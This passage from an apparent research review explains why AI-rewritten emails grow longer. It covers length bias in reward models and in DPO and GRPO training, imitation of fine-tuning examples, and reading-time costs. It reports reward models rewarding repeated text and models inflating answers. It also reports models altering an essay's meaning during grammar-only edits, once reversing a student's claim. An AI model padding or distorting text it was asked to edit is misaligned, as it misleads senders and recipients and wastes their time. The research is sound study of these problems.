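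The larger reward model was also poor at recognizing repetition. Given a post's title and the same title written twice, it preferred the repeated version in about 42% of cases, while a smaller reward model did so in only 15%. A larger reward model may be better overall but easier to mislead with padding.

Longer summaries were often better, though. On news articles, the larger model's summaries averaged 175 characters, and ratings were 0.87 points higher on a seven-point scale for each extra 100 characters. For human-written summaries, which averaged 314 characters, the increase was only 0.14 points. This fits the idea that length helps while a summary is still missing important content and matters much less once that content is included.

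In a later OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), the researchers instead asked people which summary made better use of its length. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, people were to imagine that each had been given exactly that much space. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings, so the bias in people's choices depends partly on what developers ask them to judge.

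None of these studies had people compare a short and a long rewrite of the same email or letter while checking both against the source. The instruction from the book project would be a useful start, but it only removes the advantage of length. A 160-word email that uses its words well would still tie with a 100-word email that says the same thing, although most recipients would presumably prefer the shorter one.

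## Can the training algorithm lengthen outputs by itself?

The training algorithm can add its own bias towards length, on top of any bias in people's choices and the reward models trained on them. This is because the algorithm determines how strongly each answer changes the model, which can depend on how many tokens the answer has. Researchers have studied this mainly in DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, and in GRPO, a common method for training with verifiable rewards.

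### Why DPO's reward depends on length

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, starts from the formula given earlier for the model that best balances reward against drift, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r / β). Solving for r gives

r = β × log(π / π_ref) + constant

Here π is the answer's probability under the model in training, and π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy from before training. The constant is the same for all answers to a request, so it cancels out when we compare two of them. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, which leaves

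implicit reward = β × sum over tokens of log(π / π_ref)

DPO puts the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the model to make the recorded choice more probable.

A longer answer adds more terms to this sum. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.1. An answer of 100 tokens then has an implicit reward of 0.1 × 100 × 0.1 = 1.0, and one of 200 tokens has 2.0. If the two are compared as a pair, the longer one's reward is 1.0 higher because of its length alone, which corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred.

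The sum doesn't always favour long answers, though. If training lowers each token's log-probability by 0.1, the longer answer gets −2.0 and the shorter one −1.0. Only measurements can show how length affects the size of the updates overall. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) point out in *SimPO* that longer answers receive larger updates in DPO because every token contributes to them. But DPO also multiplies each pair's update by σ(−lead), where the lead is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's. This weight falls from 50% at a lead of 0 to 27% at a lead of 1.0, so a long chosen answer that is already ahead has less influence.

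### How much longer do answers get after DPO?

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. Yet after DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β, which let the model drift further from its starting point, produced longer answers.

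The sum can't fully explain the bias. Park and colleagues calculated implicit rewards for the answers in the training data and found little or no relationship between reward and length. For the trained model's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. The bias seems to appear when the model writes answers unlike those it learned from, much as an ordinary reward model can score unfamiliar text inaccurately.

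*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) gives better evidence that the formula matters. Lu, Li and colleagues took two sets of 27,000 pairs from the same collection, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on each set and averaged its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The average was 49.7 before training, 51.0 after DPO on the first set and 40.6 after DPO on the second. When they changed the formula to compare equal numbers of tokens, training on the second set gave 49.7. The data were the same, so DPO's formula must have caused most of the drop. The experiment measured the quality of the model's answers, not their length.

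### Three ways to change the objective

Park and colleagues keep the sum but add a length term. They subtract α points per token from the reward the model should maximize, and the same derivation adds α × (chosen length − rejected length) to the chosen answer's lead. With α = 0.01, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer starts with a lead of 1.0, so its pair gets a weight of 27%. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 73%. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer.

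In tests, adding a length term to DPO kept answers much closer to their original length. Win rates rose slightly for conversations and fell slightly for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Ordinary DPO can also produce shorter answers if β is large, but models trained with the length term won clearly more often at the same length.

SimPO drops the frozen copy and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

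reward = (β / length) × log π

SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length and requires the chosen answer to lead by a set margin. Every token's log-probability is negative, so without the division long texts have lower totals, and training has to inflate their probabilities whenever the chosen answer is the longer one. Meng and colleagues found that removing the division led to long, repetitive answers and cut one model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 21.5% to 11.9%. With the division, answers were up to 25% shorter, but still up to 26% longer than after DPO.

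Meng and colleagues measured a win rate of 19.1% for SimPO without dividing by length and 32.1% with it on Mistral 7B Instruct. The division may matter less than this suggests. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 30.5% without it on a model of the same name, though details of the training may differ.

Lu and colleagues propose SamPO, which randomly picks the same number of tokens from both answers and adds up only those. For answers of 200 and 100 tokens, it uses 100 from each, so the spurious lead in the example above disappears. The table shows their results for all three remedies. The first two models answered AlpacaEval requests, and the win rates are corrected for length. For the last column, a smaller model summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with summaries from before preference training.

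| Training | Tulu 2 13B: tokens (win rate) | Llama 3 8B Instruct: tokens (win rate) | Summaries: tokens (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training by the researchers | 262 (10.0%) | 421 (22.9%) | – |
| DPO | 372 (15.0%) | 422 (23.2%) | 54 (61.0%) |
| DPO with a length term | 250 (13.4%) | 377 (27.4%) | 47 (58.1%) |
| SimPO | 336 (7.8%) | 375 (31.3%) | 32 (33.3%) |
| SamPO | 339 (17.6%) | 375 (32.0%) | 70 (65.7%) |

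DPO lengthened Tulu 2's answers by 42% but left Llama 3's almost unchanged. Lu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 was more stable because Meta had already trained it extensively, including with DPO. A developer who starts from a different model may therefore see no growth in length.

How much of Tulu 2's growth in length comes from the sum is hard to determine. SamPO removed 33 of the 110 extra tokens, or 30%. Another version of DPO, which averages over tokens and then rescales the result, removed 89, or 81%. Both make the comparison independent of length, so they should have removed about the same number of tokens if that were all they changed. The second version also had a lower win rate than SamPO (14.5%).

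Summarization is the closest of these tasks to reformulating an email, and the remedies had opposite effects on it. SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's and won more often. SimPO's were the shortest and lost two thirds of their comparisons, and some were ungrammatical or lacked a subject. In conversations, SimPO's replies averaged 15 tokens, and one was just "Sure!" where the preferred reply in the data was "I'll give you the links." An objective that discourages length can evidently remove content as well as padding.

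Developers used both kinds of DPO in 2025 and 2026. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, reports using a version that keeps the frozen copy but divides the sum by the answer's length to remove the length bias. With its β of 5, a gain of 0.1 per token gives a reward of 0.5 at any length. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the same division as the usual setting for the OLMo models. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) states that its developers used the plain sum. The terminology is also unsettled. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls the DPO objective "inherently length-normalized" but reports using the version with explicit division for six of its models.

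### When dividing by length causes the problem

DPO's developers use division by length as a remedy for lengthening, but critics blame it for lengthening outputs in GRPO (group relative policy optimization). DPO's implicit reward grows with length, so dividing that reward by length can offset the growth. In GRPO, the reward comes from an automatic check and doesn't depend on length, but the division makes the update depend on length.

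For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program typically gives 1 point to correct ones and 0 to the rest. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, A. It averages over the tokens in each answer before it averages over the answers, so each token's weight in the update is roughly A divided by the number of tokens in the answer.

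GRPO divides each answer's loss by the answer's length in tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argues that this weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token's penalty is 0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens and 0.0025 when it has 400. A model that often fails can therefore reduce the penalty per token by writing more. When answers are correct, each token in a short one gets a larger boost than each token in a long one. GRPO should therefore favour shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

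Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by length may have caused some of the steady growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during reinforcement learning. Many people had taken that growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason and check its work. Liu and colleagues also found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every text block has the same length.

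The corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum length allowed. With a constant of 1,000 and an advantage of −1, each token's penalty is 0.001 however long the answer is. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. Dr. GRPO omits this step.

Liu and colleagues compared the two versions by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems. Answers grew longer with both versions as rewards rose, so the bias doesn't explain all of the growth. With GRPO, answers kept growing even when rewards were rising only slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar difference in length. But Dr. GRPO changes two things, so these comparisons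 can't show how much of the improvement comes from the length correction.

Other results fit the critique. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a similar training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same pattern for PPO with an averaged loss, which favours longer answers when rewards are negative and shorter ones when they are positive. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that when a small Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO's averaging, its wrong answers tended to be longer than its correct ones. This is weaker evidence, because hard problems can make answers both longer and less accurate.

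### Disputes about the correction

In *Balanced Aggregation* (2026), Huang, Zeng and colleagues argue that the correction has its own bias. If every token counts equally, longer answers get more weight in total. For example, when wrong answers average 400 tokens and correct ones 100, the wrong answers have four times as much influence on the update. Liu and colleagues derived their version from the goal of maximizing expected reward, so the extra weight isn't a mathematical error. But Huang and colleagues found that the extra weight often made training less stable.

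Their compromise averages over tokens separately for correct and incorrect answers, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each group. They tested it with two models and two sets of problems, and at the end of training it had the highest average accuracy in three of the four combinations. GRPO's original averaging also beat equal weight per token in three of the four. Most of these differences were under three percentage points.

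The bias can also make answers shorter. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as minor in GRPO because the pushes from correct and incorrect answers roughly balance. In a group of 16 answers with 4 correct, for example, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so each side totals about 6.9 in magnitude. The paper reports a larger effect in GSPO, a related method that in practice discards more of the signal from wrong answers. Correct answers then have more influence on training, and dividing by length favours the short ones. With otherwise identical settings, a model that handles text and images wrote longer answers under GRPO and shorter ones under GSPO. Removing GSPO's bias made answers longer and more accurate.

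The training problems also affected length. When the same model trained with GSPO on one collection of problems, its answers got shorter, but adding harder mathematics problems made them longer. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a project on finding objects in images, adopted Dr. GRPO because GRPO's averaging pushed the model to list too few objects. Early in training, the model's shorter outputs were more likely to earn a positive advantage.

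The choice of averaging method may matter less for accuracy than the debate suggests. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to compare training methods. They concluded that averaging mainly affects how quickly a model improves, not how good it eventually becomes. Their recipe gives each problem equal weight and controls length separately, by interrupting overlong reasoning and making the model answer. *Part I* (2025) compared reinforcement learning techniques and found that equal weight per token worked better for models that had only been pretrained, while GRPO's averaging usually worked better for models that had already been trained further.

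Developers haven't settled on one method. The recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025) gives every token equal weight "to avoid a length bias" and drops the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. *ARLArena* (2026) lists equal weight per token and GRPO's original averaging as the most common choices. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers get longer but not more accurate. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes a drawback of Dr. GRPO, whose updates vary more from one batch to the next.

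### Could this lengthen an email?

The evidence on GRPO comes mostly from math solutions, which include the model's reasoning. Many current models reason in a separate passage before they reply, so training could lengthen that passage without lengthening the rewritten text.

GRPO could still affect the length of emails if a developer used it with a reward model or judge model that scores rewrites. Each token in a bad 400-token rewrite would then get a quarter of the penalty that a token in an equally bad 100-token rewrite gets. But good short rewrites would also get a larger boost per token than good long ones, so the emails could grow or shrink. The DPO results apply more directly, because they include ordinary conversations and summaries, and preference training shapes how a model writes in general. But the researchers measured the length of answers and summaries, not how much longer a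 letter or email became when a model rewrote it.

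## Do models copy the length and layout of their training texts?

Padding could also arise without any reward for length. One explanation, which we can call the imitation hypothesis, is that a model asked for "an email" or "a report" reproduces the usual length, parts and tone of that kind of text. Many business emails open with a pleasantry, announce their purpose, give the details, explain why they matter and invite questions. Sam's workshop note contains only the details, so a model that adds the other parts has to write sentences that would suit almost any email, like most of the padding in the 160-word version.

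If models copy the length and layout of their training texts, the material they add should be typical of the genre, and changing the length of the training examples should change the length of the output.

### How a model learns when to stop

A model learns from its training examples how likely the end-of-answer marker is at each point. Suppose, for example, that the model has a 1 in 5 chance of stopping after each sentence. Its answers then average 1 / 0.2 = 5 sentences. If the chance falls to 1 in 10, the average doubles to 10, so a small change in what the model has learned can change the length a lot.

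The probability that the model ends an email depends on what it has written so far. It's close to 0 after a greeting and close to 1 after a sign-off. If nearly all the example emails include a sentence of thanks before the sign-off, the model is very likely to write one there too, even if the notes contain nothing to thank the reader for.

Each training example has one end marker, and every other position trains the model to continue. A 1,000-token example therefore trains it to continue 999 times, and a 50-token example 49 times. This may be why supervised fine-tuning on examples of mixed lengths made models worse at following length instructions in *LARFT* (2026). On one benchmark, the average error grew by more than 15 points for every model, which the paper describes as a severe problem with requests for short texts. The paper suggests that long examples dominate the training, and that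 the training includes no examples of answers that are too long.

### Do the additions fit the genre?

*Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025) tested how well models match different kinds of writing. Llama and Mistral models produced new versions of Wikipedia articles, news stories and replies from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum for simple explanations. For the articles and news stories, the models received the topic and the opening of the original. For the forum replies, they received only the question.

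The models distinguished between the genres. The articles and news stories mostly came out with more complex sentences than the originals, and the forum replies with simpler or similar ones. The models seem to have exaggerated what makes each genre distinctive, whereas a single neutral style would have made the three kinds of text more alike.

However, the models added parts that the genres don't normally have. Llama 2 ended its article on the letter A with a paragraph starting "In conclusion", which called A "an important and versatile letter". Wikipedia articles rarely end with a conclusion or praise their subject. News stories ended like advertisements, and Llama models included more quotations from famous people than the originals did. These habits may come from other genres, such as student essays and marketing, or from later training, since all the models were instruct versions.

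The lengths are less informative because the prompt asked for at least 700 words. The original Wikipedia articles averaged 442 words, and the new versions averaged 821 for Llama 2 and 1,076 for a Mistral model.

### What happens when the examples get longer?

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning examples affect length comes from *LongWriter*, a 2024 study of very long texts. Bai, Zhang and colleagues asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words and found that none could write much more than 2,000. They suspected that the fine-tuning examples were too short, so they fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model separately on three versions of a set of 180,000 examples, each leaving out answers above a different length.

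| Longest answers kept | Share of the examples kept | Longest texts the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The second and third versions differ by only about 3,400 examples, less than 2% of the set, yet the model's limit doubled. The model had already seen much longer texts in pretraining, so it seems to have learned the limit from fine-tuning. Adding 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words then raised the limit to over 10,000 words. Seven months later, *WritingBench* (2025) found that most models still wrote no more than about 3,000 tokens.

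This experiment shows how long a model can write when asked for a long text. How much it writes by default is more relevant to emails. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on this in *Long Is More for Alignment*. They fine-tuned pretrained models on different selections of examples and measured the average length of the models' answers to the AlpacaEval requests. Alpaca contains 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and LIMA contains 1,000 examples that researchers took mostly from web forums. The table gives lengths in characters.

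| Fine-tuning examples | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 586 | 556 | 450 |
| The 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 rated highest | 745 | 540 | 502 |
| The 1,000 longest Alpaca examples | 1,810 | 1,104 | 937 |
| LIMA | 1,360 | – | 1,197 |

Training on the longest examples instead of the whole collection doubled the length of answers from two of the models and tripled it for Llama 2 7B. Part of that tripling came from answers that didn't end on their own. When Zhao and colleagues raised the maximum answer length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the average rose from 1,810 to 2,290 characters, so some answers must have been continuing until they reached the limit.

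The models didn't simply copy the average length of their examples. LIMA's answers are more than twice as long as the longest Alpaca answers, but models trained on the two sets wrote answers of similar length. Different models trained on the same examples also wrote answers of quite different lengths. When Zhao and colleagues tracked one model during fine-tuning on long examples, its answers got shorter after an early stage, while judge models rated them more highly. The model was apparently still learning where to end an answer.

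The longer answers contained more than padding. People told to ignore length preferred answers from the model trained on the longest examples to those from the model trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons. In another test, the researchers made the models trained on the other Alpaca selections write about as much by blocking the end marker for the first 150 tokens. Judge models still preferred the answers from the model trained on the longest examples. Training a model on good long answers evidently improves its answers more than forcing it to keep writing.

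More recent experiments confirm that fine-tuning can greatly change the length of a model's answers, but not always in the intended direction. In *InstructReplay* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on new facts cut the median answer length to between 11% and 44% of the starting model's, depending on the benchmark. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) attributes some of the long answers it found after standard fine-tuning to "dataset-specific style imitation", and others to rambling and repetition. When Poddar and colleagues fine-tuned models to shorten their answers, the ratio of answer length to target length rose by about a quarter on both datasets. They suggest that the training was too small to change how the models already wrote, or that it disrupted the models' ability to stop.

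### Do all models push stories towards the same style?

If models imitate a common kind of polished prose, their rewrites should all alter the originals in similar ways. Van Nuenen (2026) tested this in *Voice Under Revision* by having GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories averaging 244 words. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and the third just to rewrite it.

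With the first prompt, which used the word "improve", all three models moved all 13 style markers in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31%, words got 8.5% longer, and dashes became more than four times as common. The average change was 1.11 standard deviations. It was about the same (1.16) when the prompt only said "rewrite", so the word "improve" wasn't the cause. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change to 0.76.

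Contractions fell most in transcripts of speech and hardly changed in written recollections that were already formal. This is consistent with models moving text towards a common style, much as they moved it towards a typical length in earlier experiments. The rewrites were also easier to predict for GPT-2, an old model that has only been pretrained, as we'd expect if they had become more like ordinary web text. But Gemini changed the style the most and predictability the least, so imitating ordinary text can't be the whole explanation. Van Nuenen notes that the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

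The study doesn't report the length of the rewrites, but its other figures give some clues. All three models wrote longer sentences on average. Claude also wrote about nine more sentences per story, so its rewrites were almost certainly much longer than the originals. GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote four or five fewer and probably shortened the stories. Average sentence length rose by 7% across the three models, so no single model's increase can have been much above 21%, which wouldn't make up for losing four sentences from a story of about 16. Models that share a style can therefore differ in whether they lengthen text.

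Changing a text's style doesn't necessarily pad it. Replacing "can't" with "cannot" makes a story more formal without adding words. The rewrites even contained fewer words like "because" and "therefore", which translators tend to add. Elsewhere, though, the change in style did add text. One writer used a 24-word sentence to describe feeling "the purest form of happiness" after cheering up a stranger. Claude turned it into three sentences totaling 50 words, including "Not proud, not accomplished—just genuinely, quietly happy", although the prompt had asked it to preserve the author's voice. Van Nuenen chose this example because the changes were large, so it isn't typical.

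### What happens when a model only has to fix the grammar?

A request to correct grammar leaves little room for genre habits, since the essay already has its parts. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the first drafts of the 86 ArgRewrite essays, the collection that Llama 3.1 shortened in *CLEAR*. They used five kinds of prompt, with and without comments from a human expert, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. To measure changes in meaning, they used another model to convert each draft and revision into a list of numbers, then calculated the distance between the two lists.

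The study's main conclusion is that models change the meaning of an essay even when asked only for grammar edits. How much they change it depends heavily on the prompt. Without expert comments, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.051 for GPT-5 mini and 0.039 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Minimal" edits moved them by 0.240 and 0.347, but the prompt for those was "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which isn't a request for small changes. On a second measure, adding the expert's comments to the grammar prompt roughly tripled the shift. Those comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they gave the models a reason to change the content.

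Even when the average shift is small, individual edits can contain serious errors. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is the opposite claim. The edit also lengthened the two-sentence passage from 32 words to 47 by adding conditions about production costs and efficient implementation.

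Abdulhai and colleagues didn't measure length, but they print some essays in full. Counting the words in one of them, with GPT-5 mini's revisions, gives these figures:

| Version | Words | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Student's first draft | 408 | – |
| Student's own revision | 551 | 1.35 |
| Model told to revise the essay | 520 | 1.27 |
| Model told to revise it for grammar | 340 | 0.83 |
| Model told to rewrite it at a similar word count | 318 | 0.78 |

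The 520-word version contains several parts of a standard essay that the draft lacked. It states a position in the first paragraph, makes 72 words of recommendations about regulation and education, and ends with a paragraph starting "In conclusion". The grammar revision removed 68 words overall but added a final sentence summing up the benefits and risks. The imitation hypothesis predicts that models will add standard parts like these. But this is only one essay, and the expert may have asked for some of them. The student also added more text than the model did, including new arguments about jobs and attention.

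Abdulhai and colleagues suggest a different cause for the changes in style and meaning, but don't test it. Training on human feedback may teach models to write text that convinces most people, which would explain why the revisions contained both more emotional language and more logical argument.

### Which stage of training adds the length?

Researchers need to compare the same model before and after each training stage to separate the effects of imitation from those of preference training. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports such a comparison for Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems. The preference training used DPO, and the lengths are averages over 50 test questions.

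| Training after pretraining | Average characters |
|---|---|
| None | 289 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 426 |
| The same, then preference training on 9,000 examples | 446 |
| Preference training alone, on 10,000 examples | 568 |

Fine-tuning lengthened the answers by 138 characters, bringing them close to the training data's average of 457. Preference training then added only 19, which could be due to chance with so few questions. Without the fine-tuning, preference training nearly doubled the length, and the answers often rambled. Learning from examples therefore seems to have limited how much preference training lengthened the answers.

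Preference training has had much larger effects on other tasks. In experiments described earlier, reinforcement learning more than doubled the length of answers to general questions, and DPO lengthened Tulu 2's answers by 42%, though both models had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Open questions and emails don't limit how much there is to write the way the steps of a mathematics problem do.

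Later training doesn't always lengthen text. In *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025), supervised fine-tuning produced answers of about 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, while models trained by reinforcement learning often wrote less than the starting model. In the telephone-game experiment, the instruct versions of two models had a lower length attractor than the base versions.

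Supervised fine-tuning can produce long answers without preference training. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples, Llama 2 7B's answers averaged 1,810 characters. Those of Meta's chat version, which was trained on about 3 million human preferences, averaged 1,479.

Even a complete comparison of training stages might not settle the question, because other models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Bai and colleagues point out that such examples pass on the length limits of the models that wrote them. In the same way, a newer model could learn padding just by imitating the answers of an older model that became wordy through preference training.

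None of these comparisons involved reformulation. To test it directly, researchers could give the same short notes to the base, fine-tuned and preference-trained versions of a model, ask each for an email, and sort the added sentences by type. To check for habits inherited from chat models' writing, they could repeat the fine-tuning with emails people wrote before chat models existed. If pleasantries and closing summaries were already common after that training, imitation of human emails would be enough to explain them.

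## What does the extra text cost readers?

The most direct cost of padding is reading time. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Suppose an email has 60 needless words and goes to 20 people. Each recipient spends 60 / 238 ≈ 0.25 minutes on them, or about 15 seconds, which adds up to about five minutes. In general,

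extra reading time in minutes = readers × needless words / 238

The 90 words of padding in the 160-word workshop email would cost 20 readers 7.6 minutes.

Sam, who sends the email, doesn't lose this reading time. If using the model saves Sam three minutes compared with writing a concise email, 60 needless words take slightly less than that in total from 11 readers and slightly more from 12. With a single reader, Sam needs to save only 16 seconds to outweigh the reader's lost time. Padding therefore matters most in messages to many people, where a minute spent cutting it saves readers several minutes in total.

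The formula applies an average reading speed to every word. Many people will skip familiar pleasantries and take less time than it predicts, but someone looking for a deadline among them may take more. Wording also matters, since the rewrites in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* had a slightly higher predicted reading time per word than the human originals.

In longer documents, the extra text takes each reader minutes rather than seconds. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on legal research questions for which experts had written reference answers averaging 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged about 2,320 words, which would take 7.5 minutes longer to read. The extra text was largely headings, discussion of undisputed points, and background the question didn't require. Models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.7), but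 the length may not have been the reason. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with answers of about 990 words, which would take less than two minutes longer to read than the experts' answers.

### Longer explanations and misplaced trust

Readers may also take length as a sign that the writer knows the subject. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 179 people in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Two groups got multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and a third got trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

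The researchers varied how certain the explanations sounded and how long they were. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest type only stated how sure the model was, in about nine words. Different people saw the same answer with explanations of different lengths, so the length couldn't affect whether the answer was right.

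People trusted an answer more when its explanation was long than when it was short. The evidence for this was strong, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning that the results were 25 times as probable if length affected confidence as if it didn't. Short explanations also inspired more confidence than bare statements, and the evidence for that was even stronger, with a Bayes factor above 100. Neither Bayes factor measures how large the effect is.

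The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no real difference. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure. The explanations therefore didn't convey information the models had about which answers were likely to be wrong.

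This misplaced trust matters because people relied on the answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves with the model's help, and 82% of their choices matched the model's. With GPT-3.5, participants were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were much less confident after reading "I am not sure" than after reading "I am somewhat sure". When the researchers kept only the judgements for which this wording matched the model's actual confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

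The long explanations consisted of reasons, and most participants had little expertise in the exam subjects. Sam's colleagues can judge an email about a room change for themselves, so its pleasantries probably won't mislead them. The result applies better to something like Bob's business case for a new computer, where a manager who doesn't know the facts might assume that four paragraphs make a stronger argument than one sentence.

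Other experiments compared giving people explanations with giving them none. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who judged whether claims were true were also overconfident when they were wrong. However, they were less confident with a model's explanation alone than with passages retrieved by a search system, so the kind of text affects trust as well as the amount.

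### When more explanation helps

*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined how confused students responded to an AI tutor's replies. Each additional 100 words in a reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. For a student with an even chance of showing understanding, 20% lower odds would reduce that chance to about 44%.

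Longer replies generally went with less understanding, but students understood more when the reply contained concrete elaboration, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Adding text can therefore help if it makes an idea concrete. The tutor may have written more when a student had a harder problem, so the study doesn't prove that shortening its replies would help.

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a study of conversations about finance, gives another reason not to treat length as harmful in itself. It found that the link between an answer's length and misunderstanding depended on how readable and how dense the answer was. Among answers with low readability scores, longer ones had a lower predicted rate of misunderstanding. The extra words probably explained the difficult ones, as they did in the plain-language version of the doctor's note about apixaban. Like the tutoring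 study, this one is correlational, and neither tested what people remembered later.

### Expanding a message and then summarising it

Recipients can avoid reading long messages by asking a model to summarise them, as Bob's manager did. In *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025) call this cycle of lengthening and summarising a "communication theater" in which neither side engages with the real content. They propose that a model should instead interview the sender, record the answers in a structured form that the sender can check, and use that record to answer the recipient's questions. They argue that this cycle occurs but don't measure how common it is or what gets lost.

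Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to an opinion in such a cycle in *Stance Drift*. They asked a model to write an argument of up to 100 words for a given position on a debate topic, such as agreeing that "we should increase fuel tax". In a second call, the same model received only the topic and the argument, and had to identify the position from five options, ranging from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". The researchers repeated this 100 times for every position on 112 topics with each of nine models.

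None of the models recovered the exact position more than 70% of the time. Most errors were about the strength of the writer's opinion, which is less serious than reversing it. The last column of the table adds up figures that the paper reports separately. It counts a result as correct if the direction is right, whatever the strength, or if a neutral position stays neutral.

| Model | Exact position recovered | Direction recovered |
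|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 68% |

GPT-5.4 almost always preserved strong opinions, but it recovered "Agree" only 14.7% of the time and "Disagree" 13.6%, mostly turning them into the strong versions. A sender who mildly supports a proposal could come across as a firm supporter. Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work from an outsider's perspective and letting it reason longer raised exact recovery to 77.5%. However, it preserved neutral positions less often than with the outsider's check alone.

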